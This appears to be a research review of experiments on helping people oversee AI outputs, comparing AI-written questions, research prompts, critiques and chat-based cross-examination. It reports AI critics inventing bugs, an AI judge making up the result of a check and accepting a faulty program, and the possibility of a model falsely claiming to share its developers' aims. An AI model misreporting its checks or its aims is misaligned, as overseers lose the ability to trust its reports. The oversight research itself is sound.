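Lim and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds in one small study, which they ran before building the tool. Twelve students read a Reddit discussion on a topic they felt strongly about, then five slides on how to evaluate arguments, and then the discussion again. Only three changed their stance, each by one point on a seven-point scale. This suggests that a general lesson in critical thinking has a limited effect on what people conclude, though it doesn't show that the students failed to see bad arguments.

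A side effect of questions in general also came up in the interviews. In the *implied truth effect*, readers assume that anything without a warning label is sound. Similarly, a judge who receives three questions about step 3 of a calculation may assume that someone has already checked step 4.

MIT Media Lab reports a greater wish to check other sources. This is more promising than a feeling of having thought harder, since a judge finds many errors by checking, but people who want to check may not do it. Fischer and colleagues didn't test their taxonomy of questions for doctors and other decision-makers on any decisions. They discussed it with two medical and three educational researchers, who thought it would be useful, and left a trial for later.

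### Longer and harder outputs

Participants in the experiment by Danry and colleagues needed only a sentence or two of information. The meal study didn't require much expertise, either. People who said they were familiar with managing diabetes were not significantly more accurate than the others under any kind of support. The study by Ghosh and colleagues, in which AI drafts contained planted flaws, comes closest to ordinary office work. The drafts were up to about 650 words long and based on source texts of up to about 970 words, which is still short compared with a large program or a research paper.

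Length matters because somebody has to decide which part of a long output to ask about. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, the AI had already classified each statement correctly, and its questions were based on that classification. An AI that knows about a flaw in a long program could simply state it. Asking about the flaw instead might lead to fewer false alarms or help the judge understand the problem better. Testing this would require giving some judges a question and others a critique of the same output, which none of these experiments did. The explanations that Danry and colleagues used partly resemble critiques, since a reason for calling a statement invalid has to mention what is wrong with it. But a one-line argument leaves little to locate or correct, and critiques help people judge long outputs in large part by locating errors.

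If the AI can't locate the flaw, it has to spread its questions across the whole plan. In the main tasks, Ghosh and colleagues' plans had six steps, each with an assumption question, and participants had to answer at least one question. Six steps are manageable, but with six hundred the judge would have to choose which to examine, and would probably choose the ones that already looked suspicious.

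Some flaws are omissions. One of the three flawed plans lacked a necessary step, so a question about the assumptions behind the existing steps could reveal the gap only indirectly. The child's dose example also lacks a step, the conversion from pounds to kilograms. A question about step 3 can expose that error because the weight there is still in pounds. If an omission leaves no such trace, as when a legal memo ignores a relevant court ruling, the questioner has nothing in the text to point to.

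People judging hard outputs also often lack the knowledge to answer an AI's questions. The people who reported illegal posts had to apply German criminal law, and the arguments for and against each provision gave them some of the law they needed, which a bare question would not have done. Someone who doesn't know what counts as incitement under German law has to look it up, because thinking harder won't supply the answer, however well the AI phrases the question.

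## Do AI-written research questions help people check a wrong answer?

A judge who can't answer a question from memory may still be able to look up the answer. Recchia and colleagues tested whether an AI can help by writing questions for the judge to research. Their main experiment is the closest oversight research has come to testing probing questions directly. In it, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time and wrote the questions about its own answers.

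The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the UK to judge 48 problems each over several weeks. Each problem had two possible answers, and the problems were split equally between contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The law and surgery problems came from specialist study materials, but the researchers reworded them and added irrelevant details so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text.

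Everyone saw an answer with step-by-step reasoning from gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The model was right on 36 of the problems and wrong on three in each subject. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

For each problem, people used a slider to rate how likely each of the two options was to be correct. They did this three times: before reading the AI's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research without chatbots. Half of them also saw six research questions below the AI's answer and were told to follow any that seemed useful. To produce these questions, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and its answer, and asked for questions that could be settled by searching the internet and would help decide between the two options. GPT-4 also gave each question a priority and a short reason for it.

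### An example in Lojban

One problem asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options are identical except that one contains the word *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, because it took *krixa* to mean "scream". Its six research questions were, in short:

| Priority | Question |
|---|---|
| High | What exactly does *klaku* mean? |
| High | What exactly does *krixa* mean? |
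| Medium | Do the opening words mean "At the funeral, I"? |
| Medium | Does the rest of the sentence mean "can only"? |
| Low | Is there a better translation than either option? |
| Low | Could nuance or idiom affect the translation? |

Three of the six questions can't help anyone choose between the two options. The medium-priority questions ask about words that appear in both options, so a mistake there would count equally against both. A better translation than either option wouldn't settle which of the two is better.

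The high-priority questions are good, but most people would probably have thought of them, since the options differ in only one word. A screen recording shows one participant, probably one without AI help, searching for the two words together. The search led to a dictionary entry that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling, so GPT-4 seems to have been right.

The reasons given with the questions weren't neutral either. The reason for *krixa* includes the possibility that this option "incorrectly translates the action of crying as screaming", which is GPT-4's own argument for rejecting it.

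### Accuracy with and without the questions

The questions didn't improve accuracy. The experiment ran in two waves with somewhat different pay and instructions:

| | With research questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (106 people) | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Wave 1 (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Wave 2 (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

Recchia and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a gain of four problems in 48. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that a gain of more than about one problem is unlikely, so a small sample doesn't explain the result well.

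GPT-4 alone scored 75%, so someone who accepted all its answers without research would have scored about as well as either group and saved 16 hours.

A separate group of ten people did the research with no AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them got 43 and 42 problems right, more than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others got only 24 and 28. With so few people, the true average could easily be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, and the researchers didn't assign people to this group at random. But scores varied far more in this group than in the others, which suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers moved people's scores closer to GPT-4's own.

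The sliders show more than the final verdicts do. Both groups began by giving the right answer a probability of about 54%, barely better than a coin flip. After research, the average was about 76% with questions and 79% without. (These are averages of log odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, converted back to percentages.)

The strength of the evidence for the smaller improvement with questions depends on the statistical test. Comparing each person's average improvement gives p = 0.09. A more elaborate analysis, also planned in advance, gives p = 0.010. That analysis accounts for differences in people's overall confidence in the right answer but not for differences in how much they improve, so it probably overstates the certainty.

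The questions seem to have reduced people's trust in GPT-4's right answers without making them more sceptical of its wrong ones. When GPT-4 was wrong, people given the questions moved just as far towards its answer as people without them. When it was right, they moved less far (p = 0.028, in an unplanned analysis).

### Did the questions use up time and attention?

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the questions may have split people's attention between their own ideas and someone else's. The timing of the loss fits this explanation, because people with questions gained less than the others between the second and third slider settings, when they were doing their research. If the questions had only raised doubts, the loss should have appeared as soon as people read them.

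Six questions in 20 minutes leaves just over three minutes for each. Participants could skip questions, but some worked through the list. It is plausible that the questions split participants' attention, but nobody measured how they divided their time.

A difference in timing between the waves could be a more mundane explanation. In wave 1, people started their 20-minute timer before they opened the problem, so the group with questions, who had more to read, had less time left for research. In wave 2, the timer started after the reading. The time lost in wave 1 can't have been much, but the loss in accuracy was only about one problem in 48.

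The pay and time rules also changed between waves. Wave 1 paid $17.50 per problem regardless of the answer, and wave 2 added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People who finished early in wave 1 had to spend the remaining time checking specific claims in the AI's answer. In wave 2, people could stop when further research seemed pointless or continue past 20 minutes, though few did.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that these changes may have hidden any harm from the questions by encouraging everyone to research more thoroughly. But the people without questions scored 74% in both waves, and their average confidence in the right answer was slightly lower in wave 2. Only the group with questions improved, which fits the change to the timer better than a general increase in effort.

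The difference between the waves in how the questions affected people's confidence may also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.15 for that difference. The researchers didn't assign people to waves at random, and wave 2 had only 39 people. Pay, time and instructions all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered, if any did.

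Other research suggests that the bonus could have helped a little. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and offered advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people who could consult the AI got 11% of the questions right. That rose to 16% when they earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. People without the AI got 28% right without the payments and 27% with them. So the payments made people rely less on the bad advice, but they still did much worse than people without the AI.

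### How good were the questions?

To find out whether the questions were any good, Recchia and colleagues asked experts to rate those that accompanied GPT-4's twelve wrong answers. The experts said which ones would probably lead a non-expert's research in a helpful direction, without seeing the priorities. Added up by subject, the ratings are:

| | Useful among all questions | Useful among high-priority questions |
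|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 of 18 | 9 of 13 |
| Evidence law | 8 of 18 | 5 of 8 |
| Contract law | 6 of 18 | 5 of 10 |
| Lojban | 4 of 18 | 3 of 12 |
| Total | 28 of 72 | 22 of 43 |

The experts found 39% of all the questions useful, and about half of those GPT-4 had rated high priority. The ratings were somewhat informative, since only 6 of the 29 lower-priority questions were useful. But GPT-4 rated 60% of its questions high priority, so the ratings did little to separate them.

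People with questions caught no more errors, and the best-supported explanation is that the questions were weak. For four of the twelve wrong answers, only one of the six questions was useful. Someone who divided their time equally among the questions would have spent about 17 of the 20 minutes on the other five.

Still, every wrong answer had at least one useful, high-priority question, so people always had a chance of finding the flaw. The ratings may also be too generous, because an expert can see where a question leads, while a beginner may read the right web page and miss the point.

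A stronger test would check whether the questions helped more in surgery, where the experts rated them best, than in Lojban. But with three wrong answers in each subject, this experiment could detect only a large difference. The ratings also can't explain why people with questions were less confident in GPT-4's right answers, because the experts didn't rate the questions about those answers.

Another possible explanation is that the topics were too hard for people without training, whatever questions they had. One participant struggled to understand a legal problem and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A good question may only lead people in that position to another page they can't understand.

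But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The ten people with no AI help got nearly three quarters of the problems right, and the best two got about nine tenths, so at least some people could find most of the answers online on their own.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Most worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in wave 2, despite the bonus for correct answers.

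Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have counted anything that agreed with any part of GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion. *Automation bias* is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It is hard to tell the two biases apart in this experiment.

Participants' comments show how this happened. One person who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another researched each of the AI's questions to look for conflicts with its answer, found none, and so trusted the answer more.

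Using AI-written research questions to check an answer is sensible, and it works if the questions cover the flaw. If they don't, the judge checks six correct details and takes them as evidence that the whole answer is correct. For example, a Lojban learner could confirm that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" and feel reassured, even though both answer options begin that way.

Even an unbiased judge can grow more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and that research turns up a contradiction for 40% of the wrong answers and, through misunderstandings, for 10% of the right ones. That leaves 67.5 right answers and 15 wrong ones with no contradiction found. A rational judge who finds no contradiction should therefore raise their confidence from 75% to about 82%, including for the 15 wrong answers.

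How much confidence should rise depends on how likely the research was to expose a flaw. If the research turned up contradictions equally often for right and wrong answers, finding none should leave confidence at 75%. Because the questions were weak and the subjects difficult, the justified increase may have been small. To show bias, researchers would have to compare the actual increase with the justified one, or compare people who saw the AI's answer with people who did the same research without seeing it. The group of ten comes closest to this, but it's too small to establish whether there was bias.

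Searching can also mislead people who have no bias towards a claim. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which they encouraged people to search online before judging news stories. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. In one experiment, people judged each story before and after searching. Of those who had called a false story false or misleading, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while 5.8% of those who had believed a false story switched the other way.

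Aslett and colleagues point to poor search results to explain why people would abandon a correct belief, which confirmation bias doesn't easily explain. When people searched for a false story's own headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One false story was about an "engineered famine", and adding the word "engineered" to a search for "famine" brought up unreliable sites that used the same phrase.

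Surgery and Lojban attract less propaganda than the news, so the problem may be milder there. But people who take their search terms from an AI's answer, or from its questions about that answer, may have a similar problem, because they are likely to find pages that share the AI's assumptions. For example, someone checking a legal answer based on the wrong rule could find many accurate pages about that rule and none saying it doesn't apply.

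### Seeing the answer first

Both groups saw GPT-4's answer before they started their research. By the time people read the questions, they already had a fluent argument for one of the two options. Seeing the answer first may explain why the questions had so little chance of working, but it can't explain why one group did no better than the other.

There is better evidence that showing people a verdict does harm. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI fact-checker. The study focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

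People who saw only the search results and selected quotations did better than people with no help when the fact-checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, not a significant difference). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much. They did even better when it was right, but significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong.

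This suggests an experiment that Recchia and colleagues didn't run, in which judges get the research questions first, look for answers, and see the AI's conclusion only at the end. The questions would have to avoid revealing the conclusion, unlike the notes in the Lojban example, which gave it away.

The advantage of showing evidence without a verdict may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after their pool of raters had gained more practice, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, evidence alone no longer made a significant difference, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy.

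Asking people to commit to an answer first may not help much if they have no opinion to commit to. *Beyond AI advice* compares ways of combining human and AI judgments across ten datasets. When people's first answer was right and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an opinion before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they were close to guessing, so they had little reason to stick to it.

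Hiding the AI's answer from people doesn't fully solve the problem. *Beyond AI advice* also tests a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. This method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

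In real oversight, it may be impossible to hide the AI's answer from the judge. Recchia and colleagues describe an *implicit consultancy effect*, in which judges know or can guess what answer a model would give and start out leaning towards it. In their example, a person must decide whether a powerful model's claim to share its developers' aims is true. The judge already knows what the model claims, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things or because the judge's employer would like the claim to be true.

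Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test oversight methods on judges who have already seen the model's answer, and compare those methods with open consultancy, which is what the group without questions had in this study. The research questions did not do better than open consultancy, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method had done so.

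### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4, which was more than three years old by late 2026, wrote all the questions from a single prompt. The researchers had refined the prompt over several attempts, but half of the Lojban questions in the example still couldn't help anyone choose an answer. A current model would probably avoid questions that are so obviously useless. If weak questions were the main problem, we can't infer much from GPT-4's results about what a better questioner could do.

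Better models also make the judge's job harder by making fewer mistakes. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a judge has even more reason to believe it, and research can add less accuracy over simply accepting its answers. The remaining errors are likely to be harder to find. A fair repeat of the experiment would need problems that a current model gets wrong a quarter of the time, and people without training might find those problems harder too.

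Having a different model write the questions would also be worthwhile. GPT-4 was checking its own work, so it could easily overlook the same things in its questions that it had overlooked in its answer. This problem may be worse with a current model that checks its reasoning before it answers, because any errors left in its answer are ones its own checks missed.

Recchia and colleagues banned chatbots, but as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, search engines increasingly show AI-written summaries by default. Someone who looked up an AI's question today might get the answer from another AI, or from the same one. Current models can also search the web, so an AI could look up the answers to its own questions and give the judge the relevant passages without a verdict, much as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checker. That would save the judge from spending three minutes on each of six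 questions, but the judge would depend on the AI to choose the passages.

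## How much do AI-written critiques help, and have questions beaten them?

The evidence that critiques help people find errors is much better than the evidence that probing questions do. Questions haven't beaten critiques in any published experiment, mainly because nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Learning to criticise summaries

In an early test of critiques at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained language models to summarise what a text says about a topic and to point out flaws in such summaries. It used *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to imitate examples of people doing a task. Paid labellers first wrote summaries for a model to imitate, then wrote critiques of that model's summaries, and a new model learned both tasks. Labellers also rated the new model's critiques so that it could learn to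 put its most helpful ones first.

In a typical example, a story about a hard-working king ends by revealing that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the video game.

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were more serious. When the model had written the summary, labellers found a flaw in 54% of cases without critiques and 78% with them.

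Some of those extra flaws might not have been real, since people could have accepted bad suggestions. Saunders and colleagues therefore had labellers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other objections were valid. They accepted 73% of the objections from unaided labellers and 71% of those from labellers with critiques.

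That share barely changed, but people with critiques raised more objections. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this test had a flaw, so we can't tell how often the extra objections would have led someone to reject a sound summary.

### Flaws a model can detect but not state

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether their models could explain all the flaws they could detect. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries by the same model. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, with people judging how serious each stated flaw was. The estimates led to better choices than the critiques, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The models seemed to have information about quality that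 they didn't put into their critiques. However, critiques did better than estimates on simple addition problems.

Questions might help here. If a model can detect that step 3 of a calculation may be wrong but can't explain the error, it could still ask the judge about that step. But the model would have to locate the problem, and an estimate of overall quality may not show where it is. For example, the paper suggests that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor. That would help it guess which summary is worse, but wouldn't give it a useful question to ask. Saunders and colleagues didn't test questions or compare critiques with any other kind of help.

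### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training data came from contractors who put subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

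One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name could pass the check.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

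CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also to include an invented one.

Some reviewers edited critiques written by CriticGPT. Their reviews were more complete than those of unaided reviewers. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more complete but contained fewer invented bugs. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mostly by removing false claims.

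The most quoted result comes from ChatGPT training data that a person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without a critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, which probably contained more flaws to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques make a reviewer four times as likely to catch a flaw.

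McAleese and colleagues used code with known bugs for their main tests. Like tests on the misleading summaries, these can show whether critiques help people find flaws but not how often the critiques cause false alarms.

Critiques can also narrow a reviewer's attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers, some of whom started from a review by ChatGPT. Those developers accepted 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned, so they may have overlooked problems elsewhere. They saved no time, because they had to check ChatGPT's comments.

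### Checking the critic

A critique helps only if the judge uses it well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with AI models as judges instead of people. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the model that had solved the problem.

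The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying right answers and another for identifying wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything does badly. The table also shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the work themselves. Those results come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
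|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

For the three pairs that improved, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. This is what an overseer wants, but the size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

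Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. If that holds for people, an overseer could get most of the value of a debate by reading one critique.

In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges checked less once a critic was involved. One program failed when its input was zero, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge then wrote a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the program didn't have, and accepted the faulty program with high confidence.

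The critics in these two pairs were also no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they could give little help. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the failure came from weak critics and how much from judges who didn't check.

### What help did for people in 2026

The most encouraging recent result with human judges comes from a study of *default judgments*, which are rulings a court can make when the defendant doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases, with files averaging about 55 pages per case, against seven legal requirements. Some students had an AI assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement and cited the relevant passages in the files.

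The assistant raised accuracy on each requirement by 5.3 percentage points (a relative gain of 6.0%) and cut the time by 25.9%. Students with the assistant also caught more defects, though there were few to catch. They caught defects that should have blocked the judgment entirely in 9 of 11 cases (82%), compared with 8 of 11 (73%) without the assistant. They caught defects that should have reduced the amount owed in 17 of 18 cases (94%), compared with 11 of 18 (61%) without it.

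The experiment's ten-minute limit may have exaggerated these gains. When time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. Students without the assistant were slower, so they may have missed some defects because they never reached them.

Students sometimes followed the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they caught most of its mistakes. The citations probably helped, because a student could check a date by opening the cited page. But the assistant also gave verdicts, both on requirements that were met and on those that weren't, so the study is evidence for verdicts with citations and only indirectly for critiques.

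At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues had an AI fact-checker decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people, who saw the evidence it had found. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. They also showed people two AI analyses that argued for opposite verdicts, the closest they came to a critique. People did no better with these than with no help, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong.

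Two follow-up studies on a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, picked questions on which an AI was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's alone. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

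Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by an AI. The study included two kinds of help, one that listed three candidate answers and another that split the judgment into smaller questions.

| | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 36–37% |
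| Three candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With either kind of help, people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, though overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may have contributed to the drop in corrections.

The smaller questions are a weak test of probing questions because the AI had usually answered them already. On a set of questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. People were mostly reviewing the AI's reasoning, as they would with an explanation.

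Xu and colleagues used a similar method in which people answered the smaller questions that the AI was least sure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual questions that require a web search, though each figure is based on fewer than 30 items. Accuracy didn't rise on tasks about detecting deception. The researchers think the AI's questions on those tasks were about the subject of the conversation, when they should have been about whether the AI in that conversation was being deceptive.

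### The comparison nobody has run

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given one group of judges AI-written questions and a comparable group AI-written critiques of the same outputs. Several studies came close. Chen and colleagues tested questions without critiques, as did the study of AI-written research questions, and Drosos and colleagues tested short critiques without questions.

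It is tempting to compare the 50% rise in flaws found by Saunders and colleagues with the lack of any gain from research questions, and to conclude that critiques are better. They may well be, but these experiments differed in too many ways to show it:

| Experiment | Help | Items with a flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, misleading summaries | Critiques | All | Planted flaws found: 27% → 45% |
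| Worledge and colleagues | Verdicts with citations | 0% to 16%, depending on the requirement | Accuracy: up 5.3 points |
| The research-question study | Questions | 25% | Accuracy: 74% → 73% |

When few items are flawed, critiques can help people catch many more of the flaws and still barely raise overall accuracy. Suppose critiques had raised the share of wrong answers that people caught in the research-question study by 18 percentage points, as they did with the misleading summaries. Only a quarter of the answers were wrong, so accuracy would have risen by just 4.5 points. If the critiques had also raised the share of right answers that people rejected by 6 points, accuracy wouldn't have changed.

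The comparison groups differed too. People without research questions had still read GPT-4's argument for its answer, whereas law students without the assistant had seen nothing from an AI. The first group therefore already had some of the help the researchers were trying to measure. The studies also set different time limits. People in the research-question study had about 20 minutes per problem, the law students had ten minutes per case, and the labellers who reviewed summaries had no limit.

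A fair test would give every group the same mix of sound and flawed outputs and the same amount of time. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could have a model find a suspected flaw, then present that flaw to one group as a critique and to another as a question. To find out which is more useful in practice, they could ask one model for its best critiques and another for its best questions. The two designs could easily give different results, because a model looking for good questions may choose different parts of the output.

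Judges would also have to say what they think is wrong, because a judge who rejects a flawed answer for a bad reason is scored as correct but may get the next one wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that research on oversight has paid too little attention to whether judges find the real problem. They offer five datasets of long solutions, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is correct or marked its errors, so the datasets would suit a comparison of questions and critiques well.

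If judges caught 45% of flaws with critiques and 35% with questions, such a trial would need about 370 independent judgments of flawed outputs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a quarter of the outputs were flawed, that would mean about 1,500 judgments per group, and more if each person judged several outputs. This is feasible, since Shi and colleagues collected more than 35,000 judgments.

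### Critiques that end in a check

An overseer can use questions and critiques together. For example, a critique can describe a possible flaw and then give the overseer a small test that would show whether it is real.

Elasky and colleagues describe a good example. A program had to build a tree, a set of points branching out from a single root, with a given number of points and a given total. For each point, you count that point and everything below it, and the total is the sum of these counts. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, which comes from a root (3) with two points directly below it (1 each). But the program rejected a request only if the total was less than the number of points, so it accepted an impossible request for three points and a total of 3.

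Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, which all worked, and accepted the program. The critic explained the true minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, traced the program on three points and a total of 3, and rejected the program.

A question such as "What is the smallest possible total for a tree with three points?" could have led the judge to the same flaw, but they would still have had to notice that the program allows 3.

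A critique that gives the judge something to check also offers some protection if the critic is mistaken. If CriticGPT invents a bug and names an input that should trigger it, the reviewer can run the program on that input and see that nothing goes wrong. In the child's medicine example, the critique might be "Step 3 multiplies pounds by a rate per kilogram; check the unit of the child's weight in the problem." If the problem gave the weight in kilograms, a judge who checked would see that the critique was wrong.

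The judge still has to carry out the check. For the program that failed on zero, the critic had named the exact input to try, but the judge made up the result. With code, an overseer could avoid this by having a computer run the input and show the output next to the critique. With a legal filing, the nearest equivalent is a link to the cited page, as in the court study. The right check is less clear for a research plan with a questionable assumption, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their results carry over to such work.

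Another option is to ask the question first and show the critique only after the judge has answered. A judge who finds the flaw before seeing the critique has some independent confirmation of it, and one who misses the flaw still gets to read the critique. This would take more time than reading the critique alone. A trial comparing questions with critiques could include this combination as a third group.

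## What happens when the judge asks the questions?

Judges can also write their own questions for the model they are judging. This kind of oversight is among the easiest to set up, since it needs only a chat window, and it looked surprisingly effective in an early experiment.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant and two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, comes largely from practice exams for school, university and professional subjects. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. People had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they had to ask the assistant to find information in it.

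| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants gave much of the credit to how they questioned the assistant. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat between questions, so that the assistant had no access to its earlier replies. One of them called this "a natural way to cross-examine the assistant's answers". With the stories, people asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

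These scores come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had done far better alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. This was reasonable, but it removed the people an assistant is least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. This seems to have mattered little, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work.

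Chatting made people more confident as well as more accurate. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right on only 81% of those questions.

### Did the questioning do the work?

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the chat logs. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.52 messages when they got a question right and 5.60 when they got it wrong. In a second set of data from Bowman and colleagues, the gap was wider (3.61 against 5.80). People who reset the chat, which was their main tool for cross-examination, were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

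These figures don't show that asking questions did harm, because people ask more when a question is hard, and they get more of the hard ones wrong anyway. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain on MMLU may have come from a far simpler strategy, in which people answered if they knew and otherwise went with the assistant.

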